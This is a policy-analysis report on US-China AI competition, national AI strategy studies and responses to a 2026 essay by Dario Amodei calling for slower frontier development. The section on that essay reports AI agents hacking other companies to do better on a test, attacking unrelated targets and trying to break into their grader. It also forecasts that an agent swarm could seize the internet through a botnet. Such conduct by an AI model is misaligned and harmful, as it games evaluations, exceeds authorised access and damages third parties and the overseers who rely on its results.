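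The lead, measured in time, grows only if something stops the follower from speeding up as much as the leader. Anthropic thinks China's shortage of compute will do this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests the gap may already be widening as American companies use AI to build their next models. Copying narrows the gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* doubts that laboratories with little compute can out-invent the leaders, but they can replicate the leaders' findings, at least while the leaders keep selling access to their best models.

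A lead of one or two years would therefore probably matter a great deal in cyberattacks and AI research. It would matter much less in most of the economy and most of the armed forces, where people have to build things and learn new jobs, unless AI sped up that work too.

### Which country is better at using AI

Anthropic fears that if Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, China will benefit more from its models than America does from its own. Ding thinks China is bad at getting technology into wide use. It has large cloud computing companies, but its businesses use cloud services at half the American rate, and its armed forces make poorer use of commercial technology than America's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also doubts that the mix of investment, regulation and official encouragement that built China's internet companies will work for AI.

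Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, start from Ding's theory but reach the opposite conclusion, that China may be years ahead in putting AI to work. China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, and 72% of its people say they trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

Cloud adoption is probably a better guide than robot use to how quickly businesses will take up AI agents, since agents also run on rented computers. A carmaker can use welding robots for years and have no use for a chatbot in its offices. *China's next five-year bet*, from the German institute MERICS, makes the related point that growth in output per worker would be better evidence of success than the number of robots. Still, if Klaassen and McDonald are right, Ding's theory would support Anthropic's second scenario,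 in which China's models are slightly worse but China benefits by adopting them faster. The theory implies that adoption matters most, but it doesn't show which country will be better at it.

### Spies, copying and the two scenarios

Ding partly accepts Anthropic's claim that Beijing would have been first to use a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Chinese rules require companies to report software flaws to the government, but it is unclear which companies the rules cover and how serious a flaw must be before it has to be reported. He also doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. The counterargument is that the Party rarely needs a clear law to get help from a Chinese company, and that defenders can repair their software in time only if they get the model before attackers do.

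On distillation, he argues that broad rules against it could hurt American developers, and that Anthropic is poorly placed to accuse others after paying $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) adds that the whole industry accepts the technique. Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories depend on distillation could be right even if all of this is true. Osmonbekov (2026) responds to that claim better in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reporting that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit the companies' efficiency.

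Ding is more persuasive about the choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. He thinks China keeping pace is a long way from repression taking hold around the world, and compares Anthropic with the people who once expected the internet to spread democracy. He also thinks no AI is purely American or purely Chinese, since the American start-up Perplexity offers its customers a Chinese model. Alina Polyakova of the Washington think tank CEPA gives a better example. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai was the one that worked for cleaning up the damage.

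Anthropic could answer that the scenarios are only illustrations, and that AI differs from the internet because it can replace the police as well as inform the public. The ability to replace the police is a good reason to fear AI in the hands of dictators. But a model two years behind the best could still read everyone's messages, so an American lead would do little for people who already live under a dictatorship.

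Finally, Ding questions whether a large American lead would be safer than a close race. He cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors increases risk at low levels of capability but reduces it at high ones. That result concerns the number of competitors and offers little evidence about how far ahead the leader should be. Anthropic replies that companies and regulators cut corners when a rival is close behind, which is plausible but limited. Ding's stronger objection is practical. Tighter chip controls make China less willing to cooperate on safety, particularly if checks built into chips become a way of verifying agreements. He accepts that the controls might be justified anyway and asks only that Anthropic acknowledge this drawback.

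### What would change people's minds

ChinaTalk said it would count as evidence against its verdict if the government or major investors pooled resources while changing their tone in public. The clearest sign would be moving the scattered chips into one or two huge training clusters. Someone who believes China is racing should reconsider if Chinese companies get plenty of good chips and use them mainly to serve factories and customers. That test may come soon, since Polyakova cites an estimate that Huawei could meet half of China's demand for compute by 2028.

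The main evidence on how much a lead matters will be how many months Chinese models trail American ones. If American companies hand most of their research to AI and Chinese models are still about six months behind in 2028, the idea that a lead makes itself grow will look wrong. Ding should change his mind if the gap reaches two years and keeps growing, or if new AI abilities raise national productivity or reach ordinary army units within a year or two of their release.

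Specialists don't divide neatly by country on either question. Ding and ChinaTalk's sceptic disagree with Anthropic, CNAS and the Jamestown Foundation, though all of them work for American institutions or write mainly for American readers. In Europe, Ó hÉigeartaigh sees no Chinese race to AGI, but Späth (2026) calls the contest "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China in *The Great AI Game*, written at an Austrian institute in cooperation with the defence ministry. Späth also finds that open models catch up within months, so a lead seems hard to keep. In China, Liang and Li disagree about AGI much as company heads do in America, though both have products to promote.

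Views differ most clearly by nationality on whether American restrictions are fair. Public Chinese writing tends to reject them, but it would be difficult to publish anything else in China. American specialists, who are free to take either side, disagree with one another.

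## What comparative studies of national AI documents found

It is easy to find a specialist who dissents in almost any country, but hard to tell from individual quotes how common dissent is. To be more systematic, some researchers have compared whole collections of official documents. Those who compared only the United States, China and the European Union found a distinct outlook in each, while those who compared 50 or more countries found a more mixed picture, with some groups of countries that cut across the usual blocs.

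### Three powers, three stories

Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, read 81 strategies, white papers and policy reports that the three powers published between 2016 and mid-2023. They treated each power's documents as a story with a setting, protagonists and a plot.

*Narratives of Tech Wars* (2023), an early version of the same study, explains the coding scheme. The setting covered whether a text presented world politics as confrontational, competitive or cooperative, and whether it treated AI mainly as an opportunity or a danger. The protagonists were the other two powers, along with the motives the text gave them. The plot was what the government wanted from AI and how it planned to get it. All three authors coded the same three documents, revised their categories and repeated the exercise before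 coding the rest.

In the American story, the United States leads in AI but is challenged by China, and it has to win the race, or at least not lose it. In the Chinese story, AI is a historic opportunity for national development, and China catches up with the United States and becomes an AI superpower by 2030. The EU also wants to compete, but accepts being one leader among several and hopes to be known for trustworthy AI. The authors conclude that the United States and China are in an intensifying race, while the EU is more of a bystander that tries to lead on norms and standards.

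Many of the Chinese documents are instructions to Chinese ministries, universities and companies, which helps explain why the Chinese result differs from Beijing's recent proposals to the world, which are mostly about access. In one of the 15 documents that Lambach and colleagues analysed in 2023, China's standards bodies called for the country's AI industry to "seize the lead". In another, the foreign ministry asked other countries not to form exclusive groups. So the same government used something close to the race frame at home and the access frame abroad. The two are compatible, since Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues found that partnerships with the Global South were part of China's plan to avoid isolation.

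Chinese documents hardly ever name the United States, so the authors had to guess from context when phrases such as "major developed countries" referred to it. Their guesses seem sensible, but a reader who expects rivalry will find more of it in vague phrases. They also chose documents by relevance, because no agreed list of AI policy papers exists. The study period ends before China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023.

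The race they describe is broader than an "arms race", a term they rejected in 2023, and includes competition over computing power, skilled people and international standards. They found the greatest risk of confrontation over hardware, data and computing infrastructure, and much less risk over research, where the powers depend on one another. They also suspect that governments want to lead in AI partly for the status. If so, a deal that kept China in second place would deny it prestige as well as power, which strengthens Goldstein and Salib's argument that Beijing would refuse such a deal.

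### One word, three meanings

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, an executive order by President Biden and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They used a program to count terms that appeared together within a moving window of 15 words or fixed phrases.

They then calculated how much more often two terms shared a window than chance would predict. If P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y, the measure is

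NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y).

The co-occurrence score is 0 if two terms appear together as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also measured how many other terms each term was linked to (degree centrality) and whether those terms were well connected (eigenvector centrality).

| Measure | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
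| Term with the most links | High risk (0.367) | Risk (0.388) | *Anquan*, meaning safety or security (0.286) |
| Term with the best-connected links | Conformity assessment (0.455) | Education (0.437) | Generated content (0.484) |
| Closest companion of "safety" | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China mean different things by "AI safety". The EU treats AI as a product that somebody has to certify, the United States as a system that engineers should make reliable, and China as infrastructure that the state must keep from disturbing society. On this view, talks about AI safety can fail even if everyone wants them to succeed.

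The idea is plausible, but the American evidence for it is weak. A word that occurs once falls into 15 overlapping windows. In the American texts, "robustness" falls into exactly 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". The link therefore seems to come from a single passage, as does the link with "reliability", the second most closely associated word. The Chinese evidence is a little stronger, because "stability" must occur at least nine times to appear in 135 windows.

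The comparison also mixes types of document. The AI Act is largely a product-safety law, so it was bound to feature words about certification prominently. The Chinese texts are full of terms for labelling AI-generated content, which probably reflects rules on that subject more than a national idea of AI. Biden's order stopped being American policy when President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the US government's language on AI changed considerably afterwards.

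Governments can cooperate without agreeing on what safety means. Two countries could, for instance, count each other's chips while disagreeing about why the count matters. Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026), in *How national narratives drive AI policy*, also think that national narratives divide the three powers, and advise diplomats to look for narrow technical areas where practical needs coincide. Chips are easy to define and count, but Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues found the greatest risk of confrontation in hardware.

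### Many countries and few blocs

In *How countries write their AI futures*, published in LSE Business Review in May 2026, Antoine and Chalmers used 56 countries to test whether countries other than the three powers must lean towards one of those powers' positions. Antoine and Chalmers founded x.Machina, an open-access platform that catalogues AI policy documents.

Researchers scored each country's latest national AI strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scores depend on meaning rather than keywords, so two strategies can score similarly even if they use different words. A clustering program then sorted countries with similar profiles into four groups.

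| Group | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced, with more on ethics and regulation | France, Germany, Canada, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented, with more on climate and data | United States, Britain, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh, Ethiopia |
| Balanced, with more on the economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Argentina |
| Little emphasis on any of the eight themes | Finland, Cyprus, United Arab Emirates, Jamaica, Malawi |

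EU members appear in all four groups. China is grouped with India and Japan, which are not generally seen as following a Chinese model, and the United States is grouped with Bangladesh. China and Scotland scored almost the same for emphasis on delivering things such as infrastructure and public services.

This is good evidence against sorting countries' domestic priorities into American, European and Chinese models, but much weaker evidence about the race frame, because none of the eight themes covers rival states, national security or international agreements. The American document in the sample is the White House's 2025 plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A method that ignores such statements can easily group it with a Bangladeshi development strategy. India and China can likewise have similar domestic priorities and still join rival organisations, as they have.

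*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* covers 74 national strategies, 59 of which list becoming an AI leader as a goal. Most of those governments cannot seriously expect to overtake the United States, so this goal must often mean something more modest. Only 15 of the strategies list national security as a goal, perhaps because many governments have a separate strategy for it. A researcher who reads only AI strategies could therefore miss much of what governments think about rivals.

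### What topic modelling adds

Antoine and Chalmers chose their eight themes in advance. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023) also chose theirs in advance in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, rating strategies high, medium or low on six attributes. In *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, Singh, Dua and Shehu used a program to find the themes. All three work at George Mason University in Virginia, and their sample covers 53 countries, the EU and six international bodies, most of them UN agencies.

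Their method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. A topic might give high probabilities to "patient", "clinical" and "consent", for example. The program uses only the words in the documents to infer the topics most likely to have produced them. Because the results depend on settings that the user picks, the team ran thousands of models and merged about 2,400 candidate topics into 18.

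One topic covers the EU and most of its members in the sample, another covers Spain and much of Latin America, and a third covers the World Bank, India, Egypt, Uganda and several other developing countries. The United States and China each have a topic that no other country shares. Singh wrote in *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (Project Syndicate, 2026) that both countries' strategies were mainly about global dominance, research and scientific expertise.

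That reading goes further than the results do. Canada, Estonia and Mexico also have topics to themselves, so superpowers are not the only countries with a unique topic. The label for the American topic includes benchmarking, bias testing and federalism, but nothing about dominance, although China's topic does include military hardware. The team asked ChatGPT to suggest the labels from the most probable words, which adds another layer of interpretation.

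The European results seem to contradict those of Antoine and Chalmers, who found EU members scattered across four groups, but both could be right. In 2019 the EU asked its members to write AI strategies, and officials who answer the same request tend to use the same vocabulary, whatever their priorities. Similar wording among neighbours may therefore reflect a shared bureaucracy more than a shared outlook. Some of the similarity among the Latin American plans could also come from shared Spanish planning terms such as *eje* ("axis"), which governments use for a main line of policy.

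*Entangled Narratives*, an earlier article by Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2025), argued that its results challenged explanations based on geopolitical competition or political systems. The later paper is less consistent about this. It contrasts the democratic concerns of the EU and the United States with their absence in China and in a group containing Russia, Serbia and Ukraine, but its own table also puts Belgium, Spain and the Czech Republic in that group. The group's members share a vocabulary of digitisation, which is little evidence of how democratic they are.

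### The race frame in Chinese military journals

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, comes closer than any of the other research to examining individual authors. It covers 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022, drawn from China's largest academic database, whose titles contain both "intelligent" and "military". The writers include officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics.

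Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and the writers refer to it more often than to all other countries combined. They treat it as both a rival and a model to copy. Interest grew quickly after 2014, when the Pentagon announced a strategy for keeping its technological lead, and again after 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go. The most cited article in the sample is about AlphaGo's military potential.

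Hu Xiaofeng, of the Chinese military's National Defence University, wrote in 2016 that AI differed from earlier military technologies: "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". In 2024, Aschenbrenner made nearly the same argument to Americans. But two other Chinese writers, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned in 2022 that bringing AI into the armed forces too hastily could cause confusion and set back military modernisation.

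Most of the writers wanted to catch up with the United States, not overtake it. Even so, their articles are much closer to the race frame than Beijing's proposals to the UN are, or Zeng's and Xue's warnings about loss of control. These are all Chinese texts, so nationality cannot explain the difference, which probably comes from their subjects and intended readers.

The sample exaggerates how common this outlook is in China, because people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. Without a matching set of American articles, it is unclear whether the anxiety is typical of Chinese authors or of military authors anywhere. The articles do not represent the Chinese military's official position, and they end in 2022, before most of the current debate about superintelligence.

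### Why the results differ

| Study | Texts | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues | 81 American, Chinese and EU documents, 2016 to mid-2023 | Reading and coding stories | A US–China race, with the EU more of a bystander |
| Guo and Zhang | American, Chinese and EU policy texts, 2023 to 2025 | Counting words that occur together | Three meanings of "safety" |
| Antoine and Chalmers | 56 national strategies | Scoring eight themes, then clustering | Four groups that cut across blocs |
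| Singh and colleagues | Strategies of 53 countries and the EU, plus papers from six international bodies | Topic modelling | Regional clusters, with the US and China on their own |
| *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* | 140 Chinese articles, 1988 to 2022 | Reading and word counts | The US as rival and model |

If all the teams had analysed only the White House's 2025 plan, Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues would have noticed the race for dominance, because they were looking for a plot. Antoine and Chalmers would have recorded a strong emphasis on growth and innovation, and the George Mason program would have detected the vocabulary of federal agencies and standards. All would have been right, but only the first team would have learned much about the plan's frame.

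The United States, China and the EU differ in political system, military power and position in the AI competition, as well as in nationality, so comparing only these three can't show which factor accounts for a difference in their documents. A larger sample helps because it includes democracies that are behind in AI and autocracies allied with the United States. So far, researchers with large samples have mostly studied domestic priorities, while those studying rivalry have used small samples. A study of how 50 governments describe the United States and China would be more useful here than either kind of study.

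The choice of document can also matter as much as the choice of country. Antoine and Chalmers point out that the United States would have a different position on their map if they had used the legislative recommendations it published in March 2026. Security papers contain more discussion of rivals, and development strategies contain more discussion of skills and hospitals, even when the same government writes both.

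National AI documents are not fully independent of one another. China published its 2017 AI plan the year after two White House reports on AI, and some analysts saw considerable similarities between the plan and the reports in their aims and detailed recommendations. Some of what looks like a Chinese approach may therefore have come from the American reports.

### From governments to individual authors

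None of these studies tests whether nationality predicts how individual authors frame their plans for superintelligence. Most of the texts they examine are about industry, regulation, public services or weapons, and Koundouri and colleagues found that the official documents they read did not even address artificial general intelligence.

A statistical problem would remain even if the subject were the same. To judge whether nationality predicts framing, a researcher has to compare the differences between countries with the differences among authors within each country. A study with one strategy per country cannot measure the differences among authors. It could find a large gap between the American and Chinese governments even if the framings used by individual American and Chinese authors overlapped almost completely.

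Guessing a text's dominant frame from the US government's would have been wrong for most of the American texts classified in the earlier tables. The White House's plan uses the race frame, but race is the dominant frame in only three of the 14 other American texts, all from Amodei or his company. These texts are not a random sample, so the exact proportion means little.

Governments also write under constraints that private authors don't face. *Talking AI into Being*, by Bareis and Katzenbach, describes national AI strategies as a hybrid of policy and discourse, because they allocate resources and set rules but also offer visions of the future. A minister who writes that AI companies should halt may have to enforce this, whereas researchers at MIRI can propose a global halt without having to carry it out. This makes it easier for the researchers to be bold, and also to ignore practical difficulties.

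A government's vision of AI is only one of several in its country. In *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng study how industry, government, academia, the media and civil society contest the future of AI in the United States, China and Germany. Some of these groups may have more in common with their counterparts abroad than with their own officials. In 2023, Lambach and colleagues had the impression that certain communities shared concerns across borders, and wondered whether international coalitions might form around those concerns. The scientists who signed the Beijing statement on red lines in 2024 appear to be such a coalition.

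When an author and a government frame AI in the same way, comparing their texts doesn't show why. An American author who wants the US to stay ahead of China may have persuaded the White House, copied it, or reached the same conclusion independently. In China, authors who disagree with the government may be unable to publish. Explaining the agreement takes other evidence, such as what authors wrote before they changed employer or moved country.

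## How Washington and Beijing answered the 2026 call to slow AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. Officials, executives and journalists in the United States, China, France and Britain responded within five days. Because they were all reacting to the same essay, their responses are easier to compare than national AI documents of different kinds. Amodei was an American running an American company both before and after his position changed, so nationality does not explain the change.

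### Two reasons and three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He wrote that this process had begun across the industry, including at Anthropic, and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

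The second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked other companies to do better on a test. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

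This forecast is rather pessimistic because it assumes that agents will become more capable while their behaviour gets no better and defenders fail to keep up. It will be easy to check because it falls due between March and September 2027.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown earlier. When people proposed a pause in 2023, models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so he thought safety researchers could have done little with the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models have the faults researchers need to study, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is reasonable, but it has the uncomfortable implication that the right time to slow down comes only once models are already somewhat dangerous.

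His plan has three steps, which he does not insist on taking in order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors already work inside some banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
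2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and as far as anyone can verify compliance.

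Training would continue, and progress would "still seem fast", but companies would take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

Many of the warning signs appear only inside a company, which is a problem for any agreement on pacing. The evaluators partly solve it, but METR's presence at Anthropic would not reassure Beijing much, and Washington would be unlikely to believe a Chinese evaluator at DeepSeek. The third step still needs a verification method that both governments trust.

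### Why the chip controls stayed in

In his plan, Amodei called on Washington to keep denying China the best chips and the machines for making them, stop smugglers, and block Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. This demand came to dominate the plan's reception in China. Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

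Some simple arithmetic shows why he wanted both. Suppose that American companies are six months ahead, which is about the best estimate for late 2026, and that they slow down enough to reach some dangerous level of capability a year later than they otherwise would. If Chinese companies carry on at their old speed, they get there six months before the Americans. A delay of two years would put them 18 months in front. So the American lead cannot pay for the extra time Amodei wants. Either China slows down as well, or something has to hold it back, and the chip controls are the only means he has of doing that without China's consent. (If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models, as both Anthropic and Kokotajlo believe, China would slow down somewhat anyway.)

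The American controls make China's consent harder to get. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised this problem with the Associated Press. If the United States wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei has no good answer. He presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead, and Goldstein and Salib would expect Beijing to refuse those terms.

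### What changed between May and November

Four months earlier, Anthropic had published *2028*, an essay about extending the American lead, which it said was largely a matter of not squandering an advantage. In November, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which mostly outlines American legislation.

| Question | *2028* (May) | *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September) | *Part 2* (November) |
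|---|---|---|---|
| How fast should American companies go? | Fast enough to extend the lead | More slowly, with outside evaluators and coordination | More slowly, with legal speed limits on AI that improves itself |
| What should the US seek from China? | Safety talks, from a position of strength | Coordination on pacing | Coordination on safety |
| What about chip controls? | Close the gaps | Keep and enforce them | Hold the line |
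| Should anyone pause AI? | Not proposed | No | No, "both infeasible and undesirable" |

The first row of the table changed a lot, while the third hardly changed. In Part 2, Amodei still rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. His proposed law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Most of that is up to Congress, and a Chinese company that stayed out of the American market could ignore it.

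Amodei's essay is better compared with his own from January than with the company's, because the company and its chief executive had already differed in tone before the summer. Puel (2026), writing for the Paris journal Le Grand Continent, makes this comparison when introducing a French translation in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*. In January Amodei thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, and by September he was asking for it, which Puel calls a reversal.

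Dario Amodei had come to think AI was advancing faster than before, had seen agents misbehave as a group outside a laboratory exercise, and had become more hopeful that companies could coordinate on speed. His views of the Chinese government and of what it would do with a lead had not changed. He told CBS News that week that he had "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

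Amodei may have had reasons besides the ones he gave. Four days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, published widely read posts warning that AI development was accelerating dangerously. Amodei and employees of Anthropic had already signed the letter on pacing. A chief executive whose staff are frightened has a reason to write such an essay whatever he believes. Commercial interest explains the change less well, because Anthropic wanted to keep good chips from Chinese competitors as much in May as in September.

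Under the rule for classifying plans, both pacing essays are lead-then-negotiate plans with the shared problem as their second frame. Amodei wants to preserve a lead and asks for an agreement with China. His June essay on a democratic coalition had the same dominant frame, but its second frame was race. The shift is therefore smaller than the headlines suggested, and much of it concerns what Americans should do at home.

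### Reactions in America and Europe

Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the essay within hours, and the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) soon discussed new commitments from the leaders of "Anthropic, OpenAI, and others". Their support required little of them at that stage. Puel points out that no laboratory had previously committed to such measures without waiting for its rivals, but also calls the measures modest. The only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to give evaluators access.

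President Trump was against slowing AI. On 13 September he played down calls for his administration to do so, said that the United States was ahead of China, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins", framing AI development as a race. Trump is American, as are Amodei and Altman, and *AI 2040* was also written by Americans.

Other American writers attacked the essay from the opposite direction. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agreed that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but he found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an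 AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. That last question is the best one, because Amodei himself fears losing control of AI. Shultz more bluntly accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War.

Leavy (2026) sided with Trump and objected to the slowdown in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published by the London magazine UnHerd. Within the same week, a Beijing newspaper objected to the chip controls and called the proposal a plan to contain China.

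### What Beijing objected to

The Chinese government first answered at a press conference on 14 September. Asked about the essay, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). "Fearmongering" could refer to Amodei's warnings about China or to his warnings about AI, but the words "confrontation and vicious competition" fit the first reading better.

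The commerce ministry was more specific, calling the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". As Stan notes, this treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. The president had dismissed the idea a day earlier, so the conflation may have been deliberate. An editorial in the state-run Global Times said the essay appeared to be about global security but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China".

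Global Times also quoted three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, said Amodei admitted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while proposing to slow China down by restricting its chips, computing power and models. This is a fair point, and nearly the same as Lee's. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which is true but doesn't show that Amodei is wrong. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" instead of an ordinary business.

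| Who responded | Works in | On slowing AI | On the chip controls or the Chinese threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Musk | United States | Supported the essay | No separate statement reported |
| Trump | United States | Against | Wants to stay ahead of China |
| Bauschard | United States | The US cannot stop alone | Case for the danger of a Chinese lead is thin |
| Leavy | Britain | Against, as a gift to China | Agrees with Trump about winning |
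| Puel | France | A real change, but modest commitments | No position |
| Foreign ministry | China | No position | Against "confrontation" |
| Commerce ministry | China | No position | Proof of American "hegemony" |
| Global Times | China | Treats it as cover for containment | Against |

Beijing objected to the conditions attached to a slowdown, but none of these Chinese statements accepts or rejects a slowdown itself. This silence does not imply agreement. The government may have no settled view, or it may dislike a slowdown that would keep China in second place and prefer to argue about chips, on which it has more sympathy abroad.

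China's minister of state security had recently written that the country should speed up work on a system "for preventing and managing AI security risks". This is better evidence that senior officials take some dangers seriously than anything the foreign ministry said. But it is weak evidence of their views on pacing, because the minister was not answering Amodei and "security" is a broad term in Chinese policy.

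The timing also made a calm answer from Beijing unlikely. A few days before the essay, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation. China's commerce ministry had called the accusation groundless and complained that the United States was attempting to create a monopoly. Beijing read the essay during this dispute, less than two weeks before Xi was due in Washington.

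### The September summit and a dialogue with two names

The two governments kept talking despite the quarrel. On 24 September, ten days after its remark about hegemony, the commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI. It took place during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

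On a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate (People's Daily, *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties*, 2026). Xi sounded closer to Amodei than Trump did on this occasion. He said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity (ChinaTechNews, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

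The summit's main results on AI were a regular dialogue and a channel for the two governments to warn each other of incidents. The White House published the American record of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the State Council published the Chinese one. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They describe the dialogue in almost identical sentences, except that the American record calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI", while the Chinese record calls it an "AI Dialogue" about "risks and benefits related to AI".

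"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general, because he dislikes the word "artificial". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but Chinese official texts still say "AI". The name is therefore not evidence that the governments plan to discuss machines that surpass people. Comparing word counts in the two records would also be misleading, because it would show a sharp national difference in mentions of superintelligence although the governments had agreed to the same thing.

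Trump and Xi had already agreed in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) notes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, so Amodei's essay did not prompt the dialogue. The essay may have made the subject more prominent at the September summit, but there is no way of knowing how the meeting would have gone without it.

### The accord with American companies

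On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the meeting, and that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

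Amodei welcomed the accord in November because it encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the accord leaves out his purpose for them, which was to make a slowdown verifiable. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), an Axios article, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In effect, the administration accepted part of the first step and declined to slow anything down.

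### Has the dialogue met?

The U.S.-China AI dialogue has held at least one session, during the trade talks in September, which is why both governments described the session planned for November as the "next" exchange. It is unclear whether the November session took place. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and no report of a meeting seems to have followed.

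Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had described the American agenda a week earlier, in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary did not list those subjects. Bessent also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences, and that two governments could compete and manage risks at the same time. Trump had been less accommodating in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

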